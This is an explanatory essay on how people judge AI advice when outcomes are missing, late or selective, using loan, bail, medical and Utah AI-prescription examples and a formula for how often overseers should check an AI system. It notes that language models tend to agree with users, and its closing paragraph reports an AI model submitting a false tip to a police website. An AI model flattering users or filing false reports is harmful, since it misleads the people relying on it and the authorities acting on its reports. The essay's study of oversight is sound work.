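However, agreement had little effect on how much their participants relied on the model. Without feedback, reliance rose somewhat between one and five agreements, but not between five and nine. The researchers suggest that a model that nearly always agrees may seem redundant. Two differences from Lu and Yin's experiment should also weaken the effect. People were unsure of their own answers in the cases where the model agreed or disagreed with them, so those cases were poor evidence about the model, and the instructions had already described the model as well calibrated. Agreement probably matters most when people feel sure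 of their answers and know nothing else about the system.

In a third experiment by Lu and Yin, when the model disagreed with people on questions they were sure about, they relied on it less only if it had agreed with them on other such questions. If it had agreed with them only on questions they were unsure about, the disagreements made no clear difference. The researchers worry that people who feel they know little about a task may not take such disagreements seriously as warnings.

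### When people can judge advice without outcomes

People can sometimes tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that advisers gain reputations quickly and lose good ones more easily than they earn them. As Jones and colleagues describe the work, people guessed the years of historical events and received advice as a best guess and a range. They could adapt to the quality of this advice even when they never learned the right years.

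The advice itself contained several clues to how much the adviser knew. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 obviously knows little about it. An answer of 1778 is close enough to remind people of what they half know. An adviser who gives a range from 1100 to 2020 is admitting ignorance. These clues help only if people have some knowledge of their own and bad answers are recognizable.

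Pescetelli and Yeung found that agreement can also be a good clue to an adviser's accuracy when the adviser's errors are independent of the person's. In their first experiment, 46 people received advice from advisers who were right 80% or 60% of the time. Even without feedback, the more accurate advisers influenced people's answers more. People without feedback also rated the more accurate advisers as more trustworthy, but with only 23 people in that group, the difference could have been due to chance.

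A formula shows why this can work. If a person is right with probability *a*, and an independent adviser with probability *b*, then on two-choice questions they agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The first part covers the cases where both are right, and the second covers the cases where both are wrong. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with the 80% adviser on 62% of questions and with the 60% adviser on 54%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. People need many cases to notice a difference that small, and each participant heard from each adviser 100 times.

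People can learn faster by paying most attention to the answers they feel sure of. If they are right on 95% of those answers, they will agree with one adviser on 77% of them and with the other on 59%, a difference of 18 points. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do something like this, using their own confidence in place of the missing feedback. For someone who is right only half the time, the formula gives 50% agreement with every adviser, however accurate the adviser is. The students who discussed physics with GPT-4.5 were in roughly this position.

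Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, gave people a much better basis for judging an AI system. Their 300 participants saw a simulated system name either familiar shapes and animals, such as rectangles and dogs, or unfamiliar ones, which were obscure animals and shapes the researchers had invented. Participants received no feedback, but they could recognize mistakes about familiar things themselves. When the system began to make such mistakes, people also became less willing to accept its answers about unfamiliar things.

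Judging a system by its answers on common animals is a reasonable way to decide whether to trust it on rare ones, provided that it is about equally good at both. If it is excellent on common animals and poor on rare ones, people will trust it too much on the rare ones. Trust also depended on whether people were told that the model had been updated. After a run of errors, the system's accuracy improved again for everyone, but trust recovered only partly in the group that received no message. In the group told that the model had been updated, trust rose above its original level, although the system was no more accurate.

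### Applying the conditions to a fluent chatbot

These studies suggest that people can judge an adviser without learning the outcomes if they know something about the subject, if the adviser's errors are independent of their own, and if wrong answers look wrong. Each condition holds only some of the time in conversations with a chatbot.

Knowing something helps people resist a particular falsehood. Pooling their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that when people were 90% confident in their own answer, a language model was about 17 points more likely to persuade them of the truth than of a falsehood. When they were 50% confident, the difference was only about 1 point. People are more likely to ask a chatbot about questions they are unsure of. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in these experiments, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence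 were wrong.

In the second experiment, people rejected many of the bad adviser's claims without concluding that it was a bad adviser. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first four questions, the always-right adviser persuaded them 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53%. By the fifth question, the two were equally persuasive. The result may differ from that of the shape and animal experiment because a system that calls a rectangle a circle has plainly made an error, while a student who disagrees with a chatbot about physics can't be sure who is wrong.

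Independent errors are also hard to guarantee. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they can repeat popular misconceptions. They also tend to agree with users, and users often reveal what they think. In 59% of the conversations in these experiments, the person opened by stating their position. A chatbot that always agrees with a user who is right 70% of the time will also be right 70% of the time, but its agreement is no evidence that the user is right. Asking the question without revealing an opinion should make agreement more informative, though none of these experiments tested that.

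Wrong answers are easier to spot in some forms of advice than in others. A bad guess at a date can be absurd, but on a two-choice question the wrong answer may seem as plausible as the right one. A conversation gives people more to examine. In the third experiment, among people without feedback, conversations on the first four questions changed people's minds 81% of the time when the model argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. One-line hints changed their minds 25% of the time when the hint was true and 32% when it was false. Conversations helped people tell true claims from false ones, but they also made people more likely to accept a false claim than one-line hints did.

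Language models sometimes abandoned their assigned position, which usually meant it was false. They did so in 8% of the conversations in which it was false, and in only one of the 1,467 in which it was true. Over half the time, they abandoned the claim that a sourdough starter that doubles daily for ten days reaches half its final size on day five (the correct answer is day nine). But GPT-5 never backed down in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the sourdough question before testing GPT-5, but GPT-4.5 had still conceded about 5% of the false claims on the remaining questions. People can't rely on a more capable model to reveal its errors in this way.

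*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) studied how people respond to confident advisers, using invented advisers who estimated people's weights from photographs. When participants saw the true weights, advisers who were confident and wrong lost credibility. When feedback was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser seemed, the less interested participants were in buying data on the adviser's past performance. If users treat chatbots the same way, they will be least likely to look up the record of a system that always sounds confident.

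## Late, partial and ambiguous outcomes

In much professional work, people learn how things turned out, but the outcomes can be late, partial or ambiguous. A loan officer may wait a year to find out whether a borrower repaid, and finds out only about applicants who got a loan. When a doctor learns whether a patient became ill, treatment may have changed the result. Even a long track record can be misleading if it includes outcomes like these.

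### When the result comes late

Suppose a bank's AI system recommends which applicants should get a loan, and the bank counts a loan as good if the borrower is still paying after a year. The developer releases a new version every four months. By the time the bank has results for the loans it approved in January, it is using the fourth version, so the results are an accurate record of a version it no longer uses.

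Before a loan's outcome is known, a factory may close and borrowers who looked safe in January may lose their jobs. An officer who sees a default has to decide whether the AI gave bad advice or gave good advice that was followed by bad luck. By then, the officer may have forgotten what the AI recommended and why. Hindsight bias makes this worse, because people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. A log of each recommendation, the system's version and the officer's own first opinion solves the forgetting, but it isn't enough to distinguish bad advice from bad luck.

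With several advisers, it can also be hard to tell which one to blame for a bad outcome. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people command aircraft in a naval battle game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use in defense, and another recommended how many to use in attack. Players saw their final score at the end of each of six games, although a running score was on the screen.

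Scores depended mostly on when players launched their defensive aircraft. Launching them late and gradually worked best, but the defense adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, many players kept the same defense and attacked later. They were still following the defense adviser, whose advice was worse, and had stopped following the attack adviser, whose timing mattered less to the score.

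This mistake is plausible, but the experiment can't show that delay caused it, because no group got immediate feedback. The researchers also inferred blame from changes in play. They asked players after each game how much they trusted each adviser, but did not analyze the answers. The researchers suggest that players attributed their losses to weak defense and held aircraft back for later. If so, players identified the right problem but chose a poor remedy, rather than blaming the wrong adviser. With 26 players and six games each, players had only 130 chances in total to change strategy between games.

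The design also shows how a final score can mislead. The advisers were well trained in the medium and hard games and poorly trained in the easy ones, where scores were generally higher. A player who judged the advisers only by the final score could easily have preferred the poorly trained advisers.

### Experiments that vary the delay

Few experiments with AI advice follow people for long, so the best evidence on delay comes from other kinds of learning. In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025), students sorted 600 rectangles of dots into two categories by trial and error. After each answer, some students heard a tone that signaled whether it was right. Others heard six tones together after every sixth answer.

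When the category depended only on the rectangle's size, delaying feedback made no clear difference to accuracy in the last 100 trials (85% with immediate feedback, 84% with delayed). When the category depended on size and dot density together, accuracy was 82% with immediate feedback and 71% with delayed. These figures exclude people who failed to learn the task, including eight of the 24 who had the harder task and delayed feedback, so they probably understate the harm. In further experiments, the effect depended on the kind of images people sorted, so the 11-point gap is not a general estimate.

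The delay lasted only seconds, but it also hid which answers were right. Students heard the tones for their right answers before those for their wrong ones, so they might learn that they had got four out of six right but not which four. Delay often has the same effect in the workplace. A bank that finds out how many of last year's loans failed can't tell which recommendations were right unless someone matches each result to the original recommendation.

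If these findings carry over to AI advice, users could still detect a simple weakness from late results, such as poor advice about self-employed applicants. They would find it harder to detect a weakness that depends on a combination of traits, such as poor advice about self-employed applicants with short credit histories.

People also need to know how long the delay is. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman simulated four ways of learning to divide resources between activities. With all four, the simulated decision makers reliably found the best solution when delays were short or when they judged the length of the delay correctly, but learned much more slowly when they misjudged it. If bad loans take a year to show up and a loan officer thinks they take four months, the officer will judge each version of the bank's system by loans that an older version recommended.

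Long delays can also push people toward options that bring quick benefits. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* found in experiments with a simulated service firm that longer delays led both ordinary participants and experienced managers to prefer options with rapid returns. An AI system might win trust in the same way if its benefits appear immediately and its drawbacks appear later.

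Delayed feedback can also help. *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences* (Mullet, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reports that students applied their knowledge to new problems better when feedback came later. Feedback on coursework usually shows the question alongside the right answer, which gives students a second chance to study both. A late result gives a loan officer the same chance only if the bank has kept the AI system's original advice.

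### When results arrive for only some cases

Now suppose the bank's system decides on 1,000 applications by itself. It approves 600 applicants, of whom 540 repay. It rejects 400, of whom 200 would have repaid.

| Decision | Would repay | Would default | Does the bank see the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 540 | 60 | Yes |
| Rejected | 200 | 200 | No |

The system appears 90% accurate to the bank, which sees that 540 of 600 borrowers repaid. Its true accuracy is 74%, because it was right about only 740 of the 1,000 applicants: the 540 good borrowers it approved and the 200 bad ones it rejected. Approving everyone would have been just as accurate, since 740 applicants would have repaid. The system may still be worth using if a default costs the bank more than a repaid loan earns, because it avoids 200 defaults while turning away the same number of good borrowers.

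The visible record can improve while the system gets worse. If the system approved only 300 very safe applicants, of whom 290 repaid, its visible accuracy would rise to 97%. But it would turn away 450 people who would have repaid, and its true accuracy would fall to 54%.

The bank can't calculate the 74% figure from its own records. If all 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the system was right 94% of the time. If all of them would have repaid, it was right 54% of the time. A longer record of the same kind would not narrow this range, because it would still contain no results for rejected applicants.

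*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the difficulty that arises when a decision determines which cases get a label, meaning a recorded outcome. In the paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant.

Their method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 800, of whom 80 fail to return to court. An algorithm can rank the lenient judge's 900 by risk and remove the 100 riskiest. If 60 of the remaining 800 failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison uses only defendants whose outcomes the court knows, but it can't test an algorithm that would release a larger share of defendants than the most lenient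 judge does.

*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) also used differences between judges, in New York City, where cases are assigned to bail judges almost at random. The paper used these differences to estimate how defendants would have behaved if a judge had released nearly everyone. Correcting for the missing outcomes made its algorithms more accurate.

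A simpler approach is to assume that rejected applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded details. But a loan officer may have rejected someone after a worrying conversation that nobody recorded. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors makes evaluations misleading.

There may also be no similar approved applicants. Standard corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of approval, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely realistic because people always reject some kinds of case. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still gives exact answers only if the recorded details account for who was selected and every kind of case had some chance of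 selection. Otherwise, it can give only a range.

Developers can also use expert judgment to fill some of the gaps. If experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, a developer can treat their shared decision as the missing outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this in simulations with missing outcomes like those at a child-maltreatment hotline, where staff learn the outcome only for calls they decide to follow up. The method did best in every simulation except the one designed to show how it fails. Its weakness is that experts can all make the same mistake.

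### What a randomized trial can recover

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company had repayment data only for loans its officers had made, so it could check who was right when the AI would have refused one of those loans, but not when the AI would have made a loan that an officer had refused.

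D'Amour explains a partial solution by Ben-Michael and colleagues. A lender randomly assigns applications to officers who work alone or to officers who see the AI's advice. Suppose each group handles 1,000 applications. The officers working alone approve 600 applicants, of whom 540 repay and 60 default. The officers with AI advice approve 650, of whom 595 repay and 55 default.

Because the assignment is random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay. The officers with AI advice approved 55 more of them, so they must have wrongly rejected 55 fewer. They also approved five fewer people who defaulted. They therefore made 60 more correct decisions, which raises accuracy by 6 percentage points. The lender can work this out without knowing how any rejected applicant would have behaved. The method assumes that advice affects repayment only by changing whether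 the applicant gets the loan, and that one applicant's loan does not affect another's repayment.

The trial measures how much the advice helps officers, but it can't fully determine how the AI would perform alone. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, the AI would approve 100 whom the officers rejected. Depending on how those 100 cases would have turned out, the AI could be anywhere from 10 points ahead of the officers to 10 points behind. Combining data from both groups can narrow this range but not eliminate it.

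### When the decision changes the outcome

When people act on a correct warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look like a false alarm. Suppose a hospital's system warns doctors about 100 patients, of whom 60 would become seriously ill without treatment. The doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the 60 illnesses. The record shows 20 sick patients and 80 apparent false alarms, so the warnings seem to have been right 20% of the time instead of 60%. More effective treatment would make them look even less accurate. If the doctors lost trust in the warnings and stopped acting on them, more patients would become ill and the system's record would improve.

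D'Amour writes *Y*(*d*) for the outcome that would follow from decision *d*. The warning was about *Y*(no treatment), but the hospital sees only *Y*(treatment). Before introducing the system, the hospital can record its warnings without showing them to doctors and compare them with what happens to patients under ordinary care. Once doctors start acting on the warnings, the hospital can no longer make that comparison.

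### When experts dispute the right answer

Sometimes a record treats an expert's opinion as the right answer. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites research that found many wrong labels in standard collections of chest X-rays, especially among the oldest patients. Random errors in the labels make a system look less accurate than it is. Suppose each scan has two possible answers, the system gets 95% of scans right, the labels are correct for 90%, and the two make errors independently. The system would match the labels on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%, of scans, so its measured accuracy would be 86%. A perfect system would score 90%.

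Shared errors inflate the score instead. If the system learned from the same experts and copied all their mistakes, it would score 100% but be right only 90% of the time. To tell these cases apart, a reader of the record would need to know where the labels came from. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends documenting who chose the labels and how they produced them. It also recommends flagging labels that depend on individual discretion or a stand-in measure, such as the cost of a patient's care for how much care the patient needs.

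### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if feedback is prompt, plentiful and accurate, and wicked if it is missing, late or misleading. One of his examples is a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for spotting typhoid before patients had clear symptoms. The doctor examined tongues by hand without washing between patients, and so probably infected them. Every new case seemed to confirm the doctor's skill, so experience only made the doctor more confident.

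The table compares four kinds of work in which people might use an AI system's record.

| Work | When the result arrives | Which cases have a result | Does acting on the advice change it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather forecasting | Within hours or days | Nearly all | No |
| Radiology | From days to years later | Mostly suspicious scans | Sometimes, through treatment |
| Hiring | After months or years | Only people the employer hires | Yes, through training and assignments |
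| Legal advice | Often after years, if ever | Mostly disputes that reach a ruling | Yes, because clients avoid or start disputes |

Weather forecasting is the kindest of the four. People who evacuate because of a hurricane forecast do not change the storm's path.

In radiology, a biopsy can settle within days whether a suspicious spot is cancer. But if the radiologist and the AI both call a scan clear, usually nobody checks further, and a missed tumor may not be found for years. A record based on biopsies therefore shows the AI's false alarms sooner than its misses.

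Feedback is worse in hiring, because an employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have performed. People can also disagree about what counts as good performance. *Artificial or intelligent?*, which discusses selecting medical students, describes this "criterion problem" in medicine, where people do not agree on what makes a good doctor. Researchers have often used supervisors' ratings instead, but a supervisor who knows that the AI recommended someone may rate that person more generously.

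Legal advice is probably the most wicked learning environment. A badly drafted contract clause does no harm unless the parties end up in a dispute, and most disputes settle without a judge ruling on the advice. A client who follows advice not to sue never learns whether the case would have succeeded. But parts of legal work are kind. A lawyer can check within minutes whether a court decision cited by an AI system exists, so a record of the system's citations could be quite reliable. A good citation record may, however, lead the lawyer to trust the system's legal strategy too, when there is much less evidence that the strategy is sound.

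### Test cases and expert review

When real outcomes are late or missing, the people who keep a record can instead test the system on cases with known answers, as Gray Swan does with AI agents. But if the bank tests its system on old applications, the selection problem remains, because the bank knows the results only for applications that officers approved. The test also shows only what the AI would have recommended. D'Amour points out that nobody can rerun the officers' decisions, so the bank can't learn how they would have used those recommendations.

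The choice of test cases can also make a system look better than it is. If a hospital tests a system only on scans that experts agree about, the score will be weak evidence of how well the system reads disputed scans, which are the ones doctors most want help with.

Expert review of a random sample provides outcomes for cases that would otherwise have none. For example, two radiologists could independently read some of the scans that the AI marked as clear, without seeing its answer. The sample has to be random because cases picked because they drew complaints or looked unusual are not typical of the rest. How many cases to review depends on how serious the errors are. But the review measures agreement with experts, so it works best where experts are usually right.

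Experts can't say for certain which rejected loan applicants would have repaid, but the bank can find out by lending to some of them. Suppose it approves a random 40 of the 400 and 20 repay. Its best estimate is that half of the 400 would have repaid, which puts the system's accuracy at 74%, the true figure. The 95% interval runs from about 68% to 80%, compared with a range of 54% to 94% without the experiment. A bank may accept the 20 defaults, but a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random to test an algorithm.

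### Early indicators

An early indicator is a quick result that people hope will predict a slower one. For example, a missed payment in the first three months may predict a default. An indicator is useful only if it keeps the same relationship to the eventual outcome after people start using the AI. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) suggests that executives facing delayed outcomes may need to check the assumptions and evidence behind advice in the meantime, but the paper is theoretical and does not test this.

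Software is a good example of how that relationship can change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that set out to use AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. By April 2026, about 90% of changes were labeled as AI-written, and developers produced about twice as many changes overall as before. Reverts, which undo earlier changes and are one early sign of bad code, made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before.

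That is reassuring about obvious failures, but reverts miss many other flaws. Developers don't revert a change whose flaws nobody has noticed, and they often fix a known flaw with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while changes of all kinds rose 1.8-fold. They had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old code or new AI-written code. Reverts also don't capture code that works today but will be hard to maintain. And because the measure divides reverts by all changes, a rapid increase in new changes lowers it before their flaws have had time to appear.

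The share of changes that any human reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Automated reviewers may catch flaws that people miss, but a steady revert rate can't rule out that the share of bad changes rose while developers caught a smaller fraction of them. In a hypothetical example, if 4% of changes were bad and developers noticed and reverted half of them, the revert rate would be 2%. If the share of bad changes then rose to 6% and developers reverted only a third, the rate would still be 2%.

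The decline in human attention goes beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organizations. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes that used AI and to 46% for those that did not. Changes that used AI were also less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

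He and colleagues did not find that second difference within their company after accounting for each change's author, date and size. Human review declined there for code in general. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that they can't rule out harms that appear more slowly, and the revert rate can't support a stronger conclusion.

### Having users debug the system

Users might also learn a system's weaknesses by looking for its errors themselves. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants first judged ten reviews with advice from an AI system that was right on eight. Most then debugged the system on eight more reviews. They marked whether its advice was right, corrected the words it had highlighted as evidence, and immediately saw what they had missed. A control group judged the same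 number of reviews without feedback. Everyone then judged a final ten with advice that was again right on eight.

Debugging did not improve people's estimates of the system's accuracy. Across all groups, people thought it had been right on about 5.8 of the ten reviews in both the first and last sets. After debugging, people switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%, and their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, a statistically significant drop. Changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the groups, including the control group, so some of the decline may have come from fatigue, since the session took 51 minutes on average.

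The choice of debugging cases may explain the failure. The researchers chose them so that the AI was right on only half, partly to avoid revealing its real accuracy. Someone who learned perfectly from these cases would have concluded that the system was right only half the time. A fairer test would use a random sample of the system's answers, or tell people that the cases contain more errors than usual.

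## Using a record to decide how much to check

Unlike most users, the regulators, hospital managers and others who oversee an AI system can decide in advance how many of its answers someone will check, and what results would justify checking fewer or more. Utah's government has written rules of this kind for AI systems that prescribe medicine. The rules are sensible, but under any such scheme, overseers who check less because a system has done well also learn less about whether it is still doing well.

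### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, explains that patients photograph their faces and give their medical history in an app, which scores how severe their acne is. Patients with severe or complex acne go to a doctor.

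In a Utah pilot that lets an AI system issue initial prescriptions, doctors check the system less as its record grows. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state agency that runs the program, describes stricter conditions in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move on only if physicians agree with the system at least 95% of the time and the system has missed no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that should block a prescription. The agency also expects "hundreds of cases" before a company advances, which is hard to reconcile with a first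 stage of 100 patients. It describes the last stage as a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases, not a weekly sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the pilot's length at 12 months and allows Nolla to share patient data with outside auditors the agency has vetted.

### What 100 or 500 reviews can show

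If doctors find no errors in the first 100 cases, the 3/*n* rule puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3%. If they find none in 500, the limit is about 0.6%, or 60 wrong prescriptions in every 10,000. Both limits apply only if later patients resemble the early ones and the system stays the same.

Utah doesn't require a perfect score, though. If physicians agree with the system in 95 cases out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 89% to 98%. A system with a true rate of 92% would have about an 18% chance of scoring 95 or more, and one with a true rate of exactly 95% would have about a 38% chance of scoring below 95. A test of 100 cases therefore wrongly passes some systems and wrongly fails others.

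The evidence for the hard-stop condition comes only from patients whom the system should stop. If there are five of them among the first 100, a system that stops all five could still miss up to 45% of such patients in the long run. If there are 25 among the first 500 and the system stops them all, it could still miss up to about 11%. Testers can get a better estimate by giving the system many invented patients who should all trigger a hard stop.

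### Harms that appear later

A reviewing doctor sees the same photographs and patient's answers that the system used. From these, the doctor can catch a wrong severity score, an unsuitable drug or an overlooked warning sign, but not a medicine that the patient forgot to mention.

Other problems take time to appear. Acne creams often need two or three months to work, so a wrong diagnosis may show only when the treatment fails. Bacteria can also become resistant to clindamycin, one of the antibiotics the system can prescribe, which nobody can detect by reviewing a single prescription. If Nolla reaches its 500th patient within two months, doctors will have finished reviewing every case before many of those patients know whether their treatment worked.

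Nolla has to report complaints to the state, but many people who give up on a cream won't complain. Contacting a random sample of patients after three months would reveal more, and the company could start with the first 100.

### Two ways to count agreement

An older pilot in Utah has already produced results. Since January 2026, Doctronic's system has processed renewals of existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out similar stages. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, then every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes to the pharmacy, and then 5–10% of renewals each month.

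In April, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That addresses concerns about the first stage but not the later stages, in which the system can act before a doctor reviews the refill.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician looked at the case when the first wanted more information, and one or the other found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

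The acne pilot's threshold of 95% falls between these two figures, so whether a system passes could depend on the method of counting. The 97% overstates agreement because the second physician reviewed only the recommendations the first had not accepted, so the second review could only raise the score. Out of 100 recommendations, the first physician accepted 91, and the second accepted about six of the other nine. If a second physician had also reviewed the 91 and questioned six of them, both physicians would have agreed with the system in only 85 cases.

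Doctronic's own physicians did the review, although the state has begun an independent one. The company's physicians also judged that 31% of the cases the system had passed to a physician did not need one. A co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That change may well be an improvement, but the first five months' results would then come from a more cautious system than the one in use.

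The state has since tightened one of the rules. Doctronic could originally seek permission to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of drugs now needs 250 of its own. If there were ten equally common groups, the old rule would have required only about 25 cases from each. Finding no errors in 25 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 11%. Finding none in 250 lowers that limit to 1.2%.

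### Checking less means learning less

Suppose an update raises the error rate of a clinic's AI system from 1% to 5%. A doctor who checks ten random cases a week will find the first error after two weeks on average, while one who checks a single case a week will need 20 weeks on average and has a 36% chance of finding no errors in that time. Finding one error is also only weak evidence that the rate has risen, because at 1% the doctor would still have an 18% chance of finding at least one in 20 cases.

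Lee and See described people who distrust a system, stop using it and so never learn that it works. Overseers who trust a system can likewise stop checking it and never learn that it has got worse.

The average number of errors that occur before a doctor finds one depends only on the share of cases the doctor checks. If the doctor checks one case in 20, about 20 errors will occur for each one found, whether the error rate is 5% or 50%. A higher rate produces more errors each week, but the doctor also finds one sooner.

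This leads to a rough formula for how much to check. Let *N* be the number of cases a week, *n* the number checked, *c* the cost of a check, *h* the harm from an error, and *f* the chance in any week that the system develops a fault. Checking costs *c* × *n* a week. Each fault causes about *N*/*n* errors before anyone notices, so the average weekly harm is *f* × *h* × *N*/*n*. The total is lowest when

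*n* = √(*f* × *h* × *N* / *c*).

Good results justify less checking, but the reduction should be smaller than the improvement in reliability. For example, if an AI system handles 200 cases a week, each check costs $10, each error does $500 of harm, and a fault occurs once every 50 weeks, the best number of checks is about 14 a week. If faults were four times rarer, that number would fall only by half, to about seven.

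The formula assumes that the doctor recognizes every error and that the first one leads someone to fix the fault. The hardest number to estimate is *f*, because months of correct answers are only weak evidence about whether the next update will break something.

### Keeping a minimum and reacting to errors

The simplest protection is a minimum rate of random checks that overseers keep however well the system does. Utah's minimum for the acne pilot is 10% of cases a month. If Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month, doctors will check at least 100, but if it issues 50, they may check only five. Five checks would tell them almost nothing, so a small program needs a minimum set as a fixed number of checks rather than a percentage.

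Overseers can also check more of the cases where errors do the most harm. Suppose a clinic has 900 simple cases and 100 risky ones, and its doctors can check 100 in total. If they check 50 of each kind and find one error among the simple cases and five among the risky ones, the error rate among the checked cases is 6%. But the estimated error rate for the whole clinic is (900 × 2% + 100 × 10%) / 1,000, or 2.8%. To calculate that, the clinic has to record why it chose each case. It should also keep cases that came from complaints separate from the random sample.

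The third protection is to return to full review when something goes wrong. Harold Dodge worked out a rule of this kind for factories in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1943). Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row have no defects. They then check a random fraction, and go back to checking everything as soon as they find a defect. The table applies Dodge's formulas to an overseer who requires 100 clean cases in a row and then checks 10%. It assumes reviewers see each selected case before it can do harm and correct every error in it.

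| System's error rate | Share of cases checked in the long run | Share of all cases in which an error gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

Errors get through most often when the error rate is about 2%. A system with a much higher error rate rarely produces 100 clean cases in a row, so reviewers end up checking nearly everything. This protects the overseer even if they don't know the system's accuracy.

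However, the protection depends heavily on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they miss half of the errors in the cases they check, errors from a system with a 5% error rate will get through in about 3.5% of cases instead of 0.25%. Overseers can measure the reviewers' catch rate by adding known mistakes to the cases they review.

Returning to full review after every error could also take a lot of reviewers' time. A system that is wrong 0.5% of the time has about a 39% chance of making at least one error in 100 monthly checks. Under Utah's more practical rule, companies must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. For an ordinary disagreement, physicians review only the case in question.

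Reviewers should also go back to checking every case for a while after a new version is released, because it can introduce new kinds of error. After a minor update, 50 or 100 cases might be enough, since the old results are still some evidence of how reliable the system is.

### How people supervise AI systems in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

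That may be a sensible response to experience with the system. But people interrupt when they notice a problem, so their interruptions are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate how many problems they miss. Experience also may not have caused the change, since people who had bad results early on may have stopped using the agent, leaving a more trusting group behind.

The evidence from code review is less encouraging. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, human review became less common as AI began writing most of the code, perhaps simply because developers had too many changes to read. A fixed minimum level of review keeps checks from lapsing unnoticed when reviewers fall behind, because the overseer has to hire more reviewers or slow the system down to meet it.

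### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, and two months passed before anyone detected and reported the problem. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

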